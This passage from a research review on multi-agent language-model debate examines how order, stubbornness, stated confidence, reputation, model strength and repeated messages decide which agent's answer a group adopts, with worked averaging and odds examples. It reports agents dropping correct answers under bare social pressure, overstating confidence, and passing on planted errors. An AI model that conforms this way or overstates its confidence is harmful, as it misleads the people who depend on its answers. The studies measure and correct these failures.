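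The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of going first. A strong agent that speaks last may already face a majority of two weak agents, which cannot happen when it speaks first. Some of the 21 points may therefore come from pressure to conform. A debate between one strong and one weak agent would help to separate the two effects.

### Why the two effects point in opposite directions

The two experiments change different things.

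| | Simultaneous debate | Sequential debate |
|---|---|---|
| What the order changes | Where finished answers stand in the text that agents read | What later agents have read before they first answer |
| Who gains | Agents listed last | The agent that speaks first |
| Measured effect | Accuracy rises by up to 24 points when correct answers come last | The strong agent's influence rises by 21 points when it speaks first |

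In simultaneous debate, the agents write their first answers before the answers are put in order, so the order can affect only how much attention a reader gives to each answer. If three agents read the same list of three answers, and each gives the last one twice the weight of each of the others, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50.

In sequential debate, the speaking order changes the agents' answers. Suppose three agents speak in turn, and each averages its own opinion equally with every message it has read. Agent 1 states its own opinion. Agent 2's message is half its own opinion and half agent 1's. Agent 3 gives a third of the weight to its own opinion and a third to each message, but half of agent 2's message came from agent 1. Agent 3's message is therefore one half agent 1's opinion, one sixth agent 2's and one third its own.

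| | Share from agent 1 | Share from agent 2 | Share from agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's message | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2's message | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Agent 3's message | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Average of the three | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

After one round, the first speaker, agent 1, accounts for two thirds of the group's average opinion, and the three agents amount to about two effective sources. Agent 1 gains influence because its opinion reaches agent 3 twice, once directly and once inside agent 2's message, even though no agent has favoured it.

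Both effects can operate in the same debate. In a sequential debate, the most recent message usually comes last in the text, so a preference for later text would help the last speaker. The first speaker still gained in the debates of Xu and colleagues, so its head start must have outweighed any such preference. That preference may have been weak, because the debates used fairly capable models, including GPT-4o-mini, for which Zhang and colleagues found gains of only 3 to 4 points on the reasoning tests.

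Limiting order effects requires different remedies in simultaneous and sequential debates. In a simultaneous debate, shuffling the list of answers separately for each reader would spread the benefit of being listed last across the agents. In a sequential debate, shuffling the speakers only changes which agent gets the advantage of speaking first on a given question. Having all agents write a first answer before anyone speaks would reduce that advantage, because later speakers would already have a position to defend.

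### When order effects fade

The early advantage does not always last. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) ran sequential debates between agents playing a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American. The agents gave opening statements, debated for ten rounds and then gave closing statements. Another model scored the attitude in each statement from 1 to 7.

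The researchers tried all six possible speaking orders. Order had a statistically significant effect on average attitudes in debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the opening statements and first rounds, all the agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, attitudes tended to be the same whether an opinionated agent or the neutral one had started.

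One possible reason is that these debates were longer, with ten rounds between the statements, compared with four in the debates of Xu and colleagues. But more rounds would not necessarily have removed the first speaker's advantage in the shorter debates, since a pilot test showed that agreement and accuracy had largely levelled off by round 4. Once all the agents hold the same answer, they have little reason to change it.

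The assigned roles are a more likely explanation. An agent instructed to be a Republican or a Democrat has a position to return to in every round, whatever it read at the start, while an agent that has adopted the first speaker's answer to a multiple-choice question has no assigned position to return to. The closing statement may also have contributed. Bandaru and colleagues found that neutral agents moved 43% of the way back to their opening attitude when they knew they were giving a closing statement, compared with 31% when the debate continued.

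The political debates had no correct answer and no vote, so they can't show whether a fading order effect would improve accuracy. They do show that the size of the effect depends on when it is measured. The first speaker would have had a clear advantage in a vote after the second round but almost none in a vote on the closing statements.

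## Influence from confidence, reputation and capability

Two agents with the same links and the same place in the speaking order can still have unequal influence. One may sound more confident, stick to its answer more firmly, have a better reputation or run on a stronger model. Each of these advantages helps the group only if the agents that have it tend to be right, which is not always the case.

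### Four things called confidence

The word "confidence" covers four different properties of an agent in a debate.

| Meaning | Example | How it could move a reader |
|---|---|---|
| A stated score | "Confidence: 4 out of 5" | The reader gives more weight to answers with higher scores |
| An assertive tone | "The answer is clearly C" | The reader takes firm wording as a sign of knowledge |
| Refusal to change | The agent repeats C in every round | The others move towards it while it stays where it is |
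| The chance of being right | The agent gets 80% of such questions right | The reader can't see this, but a better agent may give better reasons |

The first three can all accompany a wrong answer. In the accounting debate, agent 3 had the right answer and the highest score, 4 against 2 or 3 for the others, but nothing in the procedure ensures that correct answers get higher scores.

Before a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Researchers also use "confidence" to mean the probability of the option it picks. Other agents never see this internal confidence, and it can be far from the model's chance of being right.

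### A hub that holds its ground

Refusing to move brings influence even if readers pay no attention to confidence. In the star of five agents, the hub weighed all five opinions equally and had a long-run influence of 0.38. Suppose it instead keeps 0.8 of the weight for its own opinion and gives 0.05 to each of the others, who behave as before. Its influence then has to satisfy:

hub's influence = 0.8 × hub's influence + 4 × 0.5 × an outer agent's influence

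Each outer agent now has one tenth of the hub's influence, so the hub has 0.71 and each outer agent 0.07. The effective number of sources falls from 4.1 to 1.9, so the five agents together are less precise than a plain average of two independent agents.

The outer agents trust the hub as much as before. The only change is that the hub gives the others 0.2 of its weight instead of 0.8. Because it gives away a quarter as much, its influence relative to an outer agent's rises fourfold, from 2.5 to 10. The same rule applies to agents that aren't hubs.

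| Network | Agent that keeps 0.8 for itself | Largest long-run influence | Effective number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clique | None | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| Clique | Any one agent | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| Star | None | 0.38 | 4.1 |
| Star | One outer agent | 0.31 | 4.1 |
| Star | The hub | 0.71 | 1.9 |

A stubborn agent in a clique has more influence than an ordinary hub in a star, so equal links alone don't guarantee equal influence. In the star, a stubborn outer agent has as much influence as the hub, at 0.31 each.

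A stubborn hub also has to be much more precise than the other agents to be worth following. An ordinary hub made the star more precise than the clique if its error variance was below about 60% of the others'. For a stubborn hub, the threshold was about 30%. Most of the effect appears within three rounds, since by then the stubborn hub's first opinion accounts for 70% of the group's average.

### Agents told to be less agreeable

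Language-model agents respond to stubbornness much as the averaging model predicts. Xu and colleagues used prompts to make one side more or less agreeable in the debates where a strong model speaks after two copies of a weaker one. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, compared with the same debates without personality prompts.

| Prompt | Strong agent's influence | Group's accuracy |
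|---|---|---|
| Strong agent less agreeable | +9.55 | +1.64 |
| Strong agent more agreeable | −11.07 | −5.13 |
| Both weak agents less agreeable | −4.84 | −2.42 |
| Both weak agents more agreeable | +3.76 | −0.02 |

Influence moved towards the less agreeable side in all four cases, but accuracy rose in only one, when the better model kept to its position. Making the weak agents more compliant also gave the strong agent more influence but did not improve the group's accuracy. Longer arguments don't explain the shifts, because the agreeableness prompts had no systematic effect on how much the agents wrote.

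Xu and colleagues also used prompts to vary agents' extraversion, which is closer to a test of assertive tone. A strong agent lost 3.04 points of influence when prompted to be more extraverted and 4.14 when prompted to be less so. The weak agents lost about 3.9 points with either prompt. The prompted side lost influence in every case, which suggests that adding a personality prompt mattered more than the tone it specified.

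The prompts did change how agents expressed themselves, since the more extraverted ones generally wrote longer justifications. But extraversion covers sociability as well as assertiveness, so an experiment that varied only the firmness of the wording might produce different results.

### Readers who are unsure of their own answer

A stubborn agent's influence depends on how readily the other agents change their answers. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) measured this, mainly in GPT-4o-mini, on six sets of multiple-choice questions, three factual and three about opinions or social situations. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave to every option. They then told it that another agent had chosen a particular option, without giving any reasons, and counted how often it changed its answer.

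The model changed its answer 48% of the time when the other agent picked the model's second choice, and still did so 29% of the time when the other agent picked the option the model considered least likely. The model changed only 3% of its answers when the other agent agreed with it. Changes were most frequent when the model gave a low probability to its own answer and a high probability to the other agent's.

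Cho and colleagues call the second probability the perceived confidence of the other agent. But that agent stated no confidence score, and the sentence describing it had the same wording whichever option it chose. The probability therefore measures how plausible the model reading that sentence already rated the other agent's answer. Their main result is that an unsure model readily adopts an answer it already rated as fairly plausible. It doesn't establish that models defer to agents that sound confident.

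A model's readiness to switch to its second choice can be reasonable. If it gives 45% to C and 40% to D, it has good reason to switch when another independent agent chooses D. But Cho and colleagues picked the other agent's answer from the model's own list of probabilities, so the answer carried no new evidence. On several factual tests, the model became less accurate when it was shown its second choice, which would be expected if it often gave up its best guess for its second best.

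The 29% is harder to justify, because a reader has little reason to switch to the answer it considers least likely when no argument supports it. A wrong agent can thus persuade some readers without giving an argument, especially those that were already unsure.

### When an instruction to be stubborn fails

Cho and colleagues also ran groups of five agents on MMLU-Pro questions where the model's confidence was fairly low. Each agent answered, saw the other four answers and could revise once. The agents changed 55% of their answers whether they were told to be stubborn, told to be agreeable or given neither instruction.

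This seems to conflict with the personality experiment of Xu and colleagues. Their main prompts described in detail how an agent should behave, but a shorter version without those details had broadly the same effect in the one pair of models they tested it on, which included GPT-4o-mini. Other differences between the studies may matter more. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, agents read one another's reasons over four rounds, and only one side received the prompt. The experiment also measured which side's answer won, whereas Cho and colleagues counted how often agents changed their answers. The safest conclusion is that a one-line instruction won't reliably make an agent keep its answer.

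Changing how the answers looked had a larger effect.

| How agents saw the others' answers | Answers changed | Groups unanimous | Groups unanimous and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate degrees, reasons given, disagreeing answers first | 63% | 54% | 29% |
| No description, random format and order | 55% | 56% | 18% |
| High-school diplomas, no reasons, agreeing answers first | 36% | 69% | 16% |

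The agents that changed their minds most often also agreed on the correct answer most often. Much of this gain may come from the reasons, which only the first version always included. Agents that reasoned step by step without any discussion all gave the correct answer on 23% of the questions, more than in the second and third versions.

(Showing disagreeing answers first made agents switch more. This is the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found, where later answers carried more weight, so the direction of the order effect may depend on whether readers see full arguments or bare answers.)

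### Track record against status

Batra and colleagues tested reputation more directly, using three fairly small open-weight models and a benchmark of 2,400 questions on knowledge, moral judgement and safety. Each model read a question, its own earlier argument for one answer and another agent's argument for a different one. A short phrase described the other agent as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions.

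The table shows how each change in the description multiplied the odds in favour of the other agent's answer.

| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong track record instead of poor | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Professor instead of ordinary person | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Professor with a poor record instead of no description | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

(For the first two rows, Batra and colleagues copied the model's last internal state before answering from a run with one description into a run with the other.)

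Track record mattered more than status in all three models. An agent described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than an agent with no description. When the record was poor, calling the agent a professor made no clear difference in Qwen and slightly reduced the agent's influence in the other two models. The researchers could read the agent's status fairly accurately from Qwen's internal state, but the title had little effect on Qwen's answer.

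Part of the difference may come from the wording, since "poor track record on questions like this" is a direct warning, while "ordinary member of the public" is fairly neutral. To account for this, Batra and colleagues rescaled the internal changes to the same size. The track record still had 3.7 times the effect of status in Qwen and 14 times in Llama, but only 1.4 times in Gemma. The ranking of the two effects is therefore more certain than the size of the gap between them.

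Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern with bare answers. Describing the other agent as a graduate instead of someone with a high-school diploma raised the share of changed answers from 46% to 51%. Describing it as an employer instead of an employee raised the share from 52% to 54%. Expertise in the question's subject mattered more, at least on a set of graduate-level science questions, where it raised the share from 46% to 72%.

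Deferring to a good track record is sensible if the record is real. But in these experiments the researchers assigned the descriptions and the models could not check them, so an agent with an undeserved reputation would gain the same influence.

### The reader's own answer, and when it decides

An agent's own earlier answer also has a kind of reputation, because the agent favors it over other agents' answers. Batra and colleagues swapped authorship labels and showed that agents give more weight to the same text when they believe they wrote it. This corresponds roughly to the weight that agents give themselves in the averaging model.

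Models differ widely in how much it takes to overcome this preference. A complete message from disagreeing agents multiplied the odds in favour of their answer by about 7 in Qwen and by almost 190 in Gemma. In a group of different models, an agent as easily swayed as Gemma would probably follow the others, whatever its position in the network.

The forced early answers showed that readers often settle on a new answer before writing any reasoning of their own, and that they do so more often in debate than in the reflection control. Among questions where answers changed in both conditions, early decisions were more common in debate on 64% of questions for Llama and on at least 86% for the other two models, so differences in the questions don't explain the gap. In Qwen, the gap also remained when Batra and colleagues inserted neutral filler text before forcing an answer, so the delay itself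 makes little difference.

An agent may respond to another agent's reputation or persuasive argument before it does any checking that would appear in its written reasoning. Asking agents to justify a change of answer may therefore come too late to prevent a bad change.

### Stronger models lead even when no answer is right

A stronger model usually gives better reasons, so it is hard to tell whether other agents follow it for its reasons or for something else. *Who Is the Influencer?* describes an experiment in which agents give no reasons. Researchers at the University of Tokyo had 24 agents play a naming game with three meaningless five-letter labels, such as "fmhja". Each agent remembers the last 20 labels it has heard. At every step, the program picks a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker looks at its memory and says one label, and the listener adds it to its own memory and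 drops the oldest one. After enough steps, the population almost always settles on one label.

Each population contained eight agents from each of three models in the same family, one large, one medium and one small. At the start, every agent's memory held only its own model's label. The researchers ran 108 games in each of seven families: Claude 5, Gemini, Gemma 4, two generations of GPT (4.1 and 5) and two of Qwen (2.5 and 3.5). The large model's label won most often in every family, followed by the medium model's and then the small one's. In the Gemma 4 family, the large model won 78% of the games, against 33% expected by chance. (Where developers don't publish a model's size, "large" means the most capable on standard tests, or the newest in the case of Gemini.)

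The advantage also appeared in games with only two models and two labels, where chance is 50%. The stronger model won 67% of these games in the GPT-5 and Gemma 4 families, 81% in Claude 5 and 83% in Qwen 3.5.

No clear leader emerged among models of similar size (27 to 32 billion parameters). Gemma 4 31B had 39% of the wins, Qwen 2.5 32B had 36% and Qwen 3.5 27B had 25%. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B had similar shares despite being 16 points apart on MMLU-Pro, so test scores alone don't seem to determine which model leads.

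### Assertion strength

The researchers explain the result with a quantity they call assertion strength, or w. It measures how far an agent exaggerates the majority in its memory when it speaks:

probability of saying a label = its share of memory × (1 + w × (its share − sum of all squared shares))

Suppose an agent's memory holds 60% of its own label and 40% of another, so the squared shares sum to 0.52. If w is 0, the agent says its own label 60% of the time, the same as the label's share of its memory. The largest Qwen 3.5 model, with an estimated w of 2.91, would say it 74% of the time, and the smallest, with a w of 0.22, would say it 61% of the time. The large model therefore keeps spreading its own label as other labels enter its memory, while the small model's output closely follows the mix of labels in its memory.

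In all three open-weight families, assertion strength (w) rose with model size, and within each family the model with the higher strength always won more games. The researchers conjecture that larger models follow patterns in their prompts more consistently. They estimated w from the same games whose outcomes it explains, so the match shows consistency rather than successful prediction.

An agent with a high assertion strength can still change its label. In the games traced in detail, even the winning model's agents first moved away from their own label. An agent with a high w exaggerates whichever label has the majority in its memory, including a rival's. This helps explain how the smallest model won 7% to 9% of games in the open-weight families, because the larger models helped spread its label once it had taken hold.

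The result may not carry over fully to debates, where agents exchange arguments about questions with right answers, but it suggests that a strong model can have more influence than its arguments justify. If the same tendency holds in debate, a strong model would usually lead the group but might reinforce a wrong answer it had encountered often enough.

### Whether a stated score can be trusted

Stated confidence scores could help a group follow the right agents if the scores track correctness. A score is calibrated if it matches the agent's success rate, so that 80% of answers scored 8 out of 10 are right. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe language models as systematically overconfident in the scores they state, citing a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues. A high score from a model not trained to calibrate its scores is therefore weak evidence that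 its answer is right.

Overconfidence doesn't necessarily distort a vote, however. Suppose two agents have the right answer, three share a wrong one, and the group weights each agent's answer by the confidence that agent states.

| Score of each correct agent | Score of each wrong agent | Weight on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 40% |
| 8 | 4 | 57% |
| 4 | 8 | 25% |

Weighting votes by confidence gives the same result as an ordinary vote if every agent is equally overconfident. Weighting helps only if right answers tend to get higher confidence scores than wrong answers to the same question. A score's absolute level matters when a program compares it with a fixed threshold, as PEAR's router does.

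In Choi and colleagues' counting model, debate leaves the expected belief in the correct answer unchanged. Starting from this model, Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected belief rises if agents weight answers by confidence and more confident answers are more often right. The proof depends on the second condition, and by the same reasoning, debate would make the group worse if wrong agents were usually more confident.

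To meet the condition, Zhu and colleagues trained models to state more accurate confidence scores. Each score is converted to a number between 0 and 1. The reward is proportional to the logarithm of that number when the answer is right, and to the logarithm of 1 minus that number when it is wrong. An agent that is right 60% of the time receives −0.67 on average if it states 0.6 and −0.98 if it states 0.9, so it does better by reporting its true accuracy. A further reward for correct revised answers teaches agents to use the scores they read.

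They tested groups of five copies of one model in a clique. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate after confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Diverse first answers, trained without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Diverse first answers, trained with confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

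Confidence training improved on ordinary debate by 4 to 5 points, but ordinary debate did worse than a simple vote. The gain over the vote was 1 to 2.5 points. The last two rows separate the effect of confidence from that of training in general. Confidence added about 2 points in Qwen and 1 in Llama.

To diversify the first answers, Zhu and colleagues drew ten and kept five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of debates in which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. A right answer added this way may have only one supporter, so it needs more than an equal share of influence to win. Good confidence scores can give its supporter that extra influence.

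These gains don't show what an untrained agent does with a stated score. To find out, a researcher would have to change only the score in a message. Groups of different models may also be harder to train, because a score of 8 from one model may mean the same as a 5 from another.

Weighting by confidence is also designed to concentrate influence. If one of five agents states a confidence score of 10 and the other four each state 2, the first holds 56% of the weight, and the group has 2.8 effective sources. That weight is justified if the agent is well calibrated, but an overconfident agent could get it just by stating a 10.

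## How repeated critique makes one answer look like many

An answer can gain influence simply because several agents repeat it, if a reader counts each repetition as separate evidence.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, C and D, and D is right.

1. Agent 1 finds evidence that favours C by 3 to 1. Such evidence turns up three times as often when C is right as when D is right.
2. Agents 2 and 3 have no evidence of their own. They read agent 1's message, adopt C and recommend it in their critiques.
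3. Agent 4 has evidence that favours D by 5 to 1. It now reads three messages in favour of C.

If agent 4 had no initial preference, it can combine independent pieces of evidence by multiplying their odds. It should count the evidence for C once, which gives odds of 5 to 3 in favour of D. If it mistakes the three messages for three independent findings, it counts that evidence as 3 × 3 × 3, which gives odds of 27 to 5 in favour of C.

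| Times agent 4 counts the evidence for C | Odds of D against C | Chance that D is right |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 5 to 3 | 63% |
| Twice | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| Three times | 5 to 27 | 16% |

One extra count is enough to make agent 4 switch to C. The group then votes four to none for the wrong answer, although agent 4 had better evidence than agent 1.

### Persuasion bias

*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) describes this mistake in people and calls it persuasion bias. People with this bias fail to account for possible repetition in the information they receive. In the paper's model, a person's influence on the group depends on connections as well as accuracy. A well-connected person's opinion can reach the same listener by several routes, and the listener counts it each time.

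Repeated averaging has the same flaw. In the five-agent star, the hub's weight on its own starting opinion rose from 0.20 after one round to 0.44 after two, because it averaged the outer agents' updated opinions as if they were independent of its own.

To avoid mistaking one answer for many, a reader has to know which messages each agent had read before writing its own. This is easy after one round but becomes hard within a few, because each message may then contain parts of many earlier ones.

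### How language models treat copies

The most direct test uses news reports instead of debates. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed four language models false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. Because the people were invented, the models could judge the claims only from the reports. The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

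| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three reworded reports, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
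| Three reworded reports, with a note that they rewrite one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

The two small models, Llama and phi4, accepted far more claims when three outlets carried the same text. The increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant, and Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost every report. Llama's increase depended on the number of outlets, since it accepted claims no more often with three copies from one outlet than with one report. A debate resembles the three-outlet case because the copies arrive under different agents' names.

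Agents in a debate also usually restate an answer in their own words. Rewording made the claims more persuasive to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted all of them. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar finding from *GroupQA*, a 2026 study by Naphade, that paraphrased repetition can persuade a model more than distinct supporting documents do.

With ten identical reports, Llama accepted 44% of the claims and phi4 50%, fewer than with three, so the effect does not keep growing as it does in the worked example. Prior knowledge also partly protects a model. When the false claims contradicted well-known facts, three copies raised acceptance from 6–7% to between 16% and 31% in the three models for which Metales and colleagues give figures. Agents in a debate have usually worked out an answer before they read any messages, so they are probably harder to sway than a model reading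 about invented people.

However, a reader can give up a better answer even without repetition. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) measured how much weight models keep on their initial preferences when someone suggests an answer. A reader that follows the rules of probability keeps a weight of 1, but on arithmetic questions the models kept between 0.20 and 0.65. At 0.65, agent 4's odds of 5 to 1 shrink to about 2.8 to 1 (5 raised to the power 0.65), and a single message worth 3 to 1 narrowly outweighs them. An agent's switch to a repeated answer therefore does not prove that it counted copies, and an experimenter has to vary the number of copies to show that.

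### When agreement adds evidence

Repetition is not always empty. If agents 2 and 3 had each checked agent 1's reasoning, their agreement would tell agent 4 something. The value of an endorsement depends on how much more often the critic endorses right answers than wrong ones:

value of an endorsement = chance of endorsing a right answer ÷ chance of endorsing a wrong answer

The next table applies this to the two critics in the example, with illustrative rates and the assumption that their mistakes are independent.

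| How agents 2 and 3 work | Endorse a right answer | Endorse a wrong answer | Value of each endorsement | Odds of D against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They copy | 100% | 100% | 1 | 5 to 3 |
| They check loosely | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 5 to 6.75 |
| They check carefully | 90% | 30% | 3 | 5 to 27 |

If the critics check carefully, odds of 27 to 5 against D are correct. They would still have led agent 4 to the wrong answer here, because good evidence can sometimes be misleading. Agent 4 sees three messages for C in every row, so it can't choose the right odds by counting messages.

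Many critics will fall between copying and independent checking. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence agreement provides in that middle range. In their puzzles, two sources each issue three reports about a yes-or-no fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. They varied how strongly errors were correlated among reports from the same source. The last column below assumes even prior odds and one source whose three reports agree.

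| Correlation between reports | Number of independent reports the three are worth | Chance that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

Even a modest correlation between three agreeing reports removes most of the value of the second and third. When the prompt stated the correlation, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the reports almost exactly the right weight. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave the three reports a weight of 2.64 at a correlation of 0.3 and 2.18 at 0.6, both well above the correct values.

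Telling models to count each source only once is a risky remedy. Shao and colleagues found that this instruction helped Haiku when the reports were copies but hurt it when they were independent. With independent reports, Opus and Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction, but a typical answer was off by about 21 percentage points with it.

Agents in a debate also don't know how correlated the answers they see are. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, argues that a method that has only the reports generally can't tell copying from independent confirmation, because both can produce identical reports. In the paper's experiments, up to 32 reports drew on the same evidence, and a method that treated them as independent became far too certain. Its estimated range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report and 26% with 32.

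A debate transcript records which messages each agent had seen. An agent that answered before seeing any other answers can't have copied one, though it may share a misconception with other agents. If an agent answered after seeing the others' answers, the transcript doesn't show whether it checked the answer or just copied it.

Agents that can check an answer also don't always do so. Kawada and Kellis asked models to judge a proposed answer in one trial and to answer the same question with that proposal in view in another. On logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected as judges. A critique that judges an answer separately may therefore be better evidence about that answer than a revised answer that agrees with it.

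### Similar answers and shared misconceptions

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, developed a theory of how similar messages steer a debate. They suppose that a model reads the question and the messages, infers an underlying idea (a "concept") that could have produced them, and then writes its answer from that concept. Their main assumption is that once the concept and the model are fixed, the question and the messages have no further effect on the answer. For two competing concepts, one right and one wrong, their formula reduces to:

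odds of the wrong concept = odds from the question alone × effect of message 1 × … × effect of message n

The effect of a message is how many times as likely the reader considers that message under the wrong concept as under the right one. If m messages are identical, the reader multiplies by the same effect m times. In the worked example, three copies with an effect of 3 give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar messages grows without limit, the next answer depends only on the concept that best fits those messages, and not on the question or the other agents' messages. How quickly this happens depends on how much each message changes the odds. Five copies of a message that multiplies the odds by 1.2 multiply them by about 2.5 in total, while five copies of a message that triples the odds multiply them by 243.

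They also consider misconceptions that agents share before the debate begins. They define a model as having a misconception if it treats a wrong concept as a better explanation of the question than the right one in more than half of the relevant cases. They prove that the group's expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. They argue that adding agents is unlikely to help, because models trained on similar data tend to have the same misconceptions.

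The theory multiplies the effects of all the messages, which treats them as independent once the concept is fixed. Its formula therefore counts each copy of a message as separate evidence, but the theory does not establish that language models do the same.

Estornell and Liu tested the prediction in debates among 12 models. They prompted some of the models to give a randomly chosen answer and the rest to give a different one, then showed each model 11 of these responses. The more responses contained the chosen answer, the more often the models gave it in the next round. Because the choice was random, the answer's correctness can't explain the trend. But a careful reader who believed the responses were independent would also have moved towards the more common answer, so the test doesn't distinguish double counting from reasonable trust.

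Keeping only the five most dissimilar responses, which Estornell and Liu call diversity pruning, weakened the effect. They combined this pruning with selecting the responses most relevant to the question and having a model find and correct errors in the responses. Together, the three changes shifted accuracy by between −1 and +15 percentage points compared with ordinary debate, depending on the models and the test. These figures don't isolate the benefit of removing repetition, and some of the changes did harm when used alone. Pruning by similarity can also discard an independent confirmation as readily as a copy.

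### Errors that travel in reused text

When agents build on one another's text, an error can spread without any agent arguing for it. Xie and colleagues attribute the spread of an error they planted to this reuse. A paraphrased error is hard to trace to its origin, so the copies look more independent than they are.

Xie and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model to the spread. In each round, every agent that has adopted the error and can write to a given reader gets one chance to pass it on. If each chance succeeds with probability β, then:

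chance that the reader adopts the error = 1 − (1 − β)^(number of such agents)

For frameworks without a central agent, their estimate of β was 0.37. A reader then has a 37% chance of adopting the error if one agent sends it, 60% if two do and 75% if three do. If three agents send it in each of two rounds, the chance is 94%. The formula gives the same result whether the three agents found the error independently or copied it from one another.

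The model closely matched the observed spread, but this is limited evidence that repeated copies of an answer influence readers more than one copy does. Xie and colleagues compared only two formulas, and both assume that the effect of repeated exposure adds up. A better test would include a formula in which only the first mention matters.

Their estimates also suggest that agents rarely drop an error. Between 0% and 2.5% of agents did so per round, depending on the network. Xie and colleagues argue that corrections become harder with time because later work depends on the error. In their test, 1.0 rounds' worth of contaminated text had built up on average before a correction at step 2, and 3.9 before one at step 6. This amount naturally grows with delay, and it doesn't measure how hard the error was to correct.

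### Two kinds of frequently targeted agent

The phrase "frequently targeted agent" can mean either an agent with a high out-degree, whose critiques go to many targets, or an agent whose own answer attracts many critiques. In the second case, critics restate the answer to discuss it, which may make the answer more prominent even if the agent writes little.

The evidence on out-degree and hubs concerns agents that send many critiques, and there is little direct evidence about agents that receive many. PEAR can't provide it because every agent there receives the same number of critiques. Feng and colleagues also send each critique only to its target, so a critic that restates agent 1's answer in a critique of agent 1 repeats it only to agent 1. This may reinforce agent 1's belief, but it doesn't show the answer to a third agent. Repetition can still build up in PEAR when agents adopt an answer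 and then defend it in their critiques of others.

In debates where everyone reads everything, critics could spread an answer more widely. A related study, *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), makes this plausible. It found that changes in belief depended on what peers passed on as well as on the persuader's own reach. But the networks had 18 to 42 agents discussing public policy, and the researchers ran each set-up with only two random seeds.

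Experiments with people suggest a different reason why an agent that receives many messages might gain influence. In *Influential listeners*, Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012) found that people had more influence after repeated communication if they listened to many others or if many others listened to them. Group members may have assumed that someone who listens widely knows more. A laboratory experiment published in 2015 contradicts this. Its results fitted the model of DeMarzo and colleagues, not a rule that gives the most influence to people with the most incoming links.

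Neither experiment involved criticism, and criticism might have the opposite effect. A critic that quotes an answer to reject it repeats the answer but also gives a reason against it. A researcher could test which effect is stronger by fixing the agents' first answers, then independently varying how many critiques mention a particular answer and whether those critiques endorse or reject it.

### Masking wrong messages

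Another approach is to remove wrong messages before agents read them again. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a mathematics benchmark in which one agent starts with the right answer, reads another agent's wrong solution and switches to a wrong one in the next round. The paper calls messages from the previous round "memories".

Their analysis assumes that an agent's chance of answering correctly falls with the number of wrong messages it reads:

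chance of a correct answer = e^(−α × number of wrong messages)

The constant α measures how easily wrong messages mislead the agent. If α is 0.3, the agent's chance of answering correctly is 74% with one wrong message, 55% with two and 41% with three. Tian and colleagues conclude from this that removing wrong messages always helps, but that adding agents sometimes doesn't. The first conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that each wrong message lowers the chance of a correct answer.

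The formula is also a rough approximation. It implies that an agent is always right if it reads no wrong messages, and it leaves out any benefit from correct ones. In the formula, each copy of a wrong answer does as much damage as a new argument for it, so the formula again assumes double counting.

Tian and colleagues add a step between rounds. Agents mark each message from the previous round to keep or remove, then answer again using only the messages they kept. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) describes two versions of this step. The agents judge the messages explicitly in one version, while in the other the program uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a piece of text. Tian and colleagues report that masking messages this way generally gave better results than ordinary debate on mathematics problems and MMLU-Pro.

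Masking has an advantage over asking agents to be careful, because Kawada and Kellis found that models often adopt an answer they can recognise as wrong, and an agent can't adopt an answer from a message it no longer sees. But masking depends on agents recognising errors. If they all share a misconception, they may keep every message that contains it and remove the one that is right. Masking also leaves duplicates in place when agents judge them correct, so one mistaken judgement about an argument can let all its copies through.

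## How a group settles on a wrong answer

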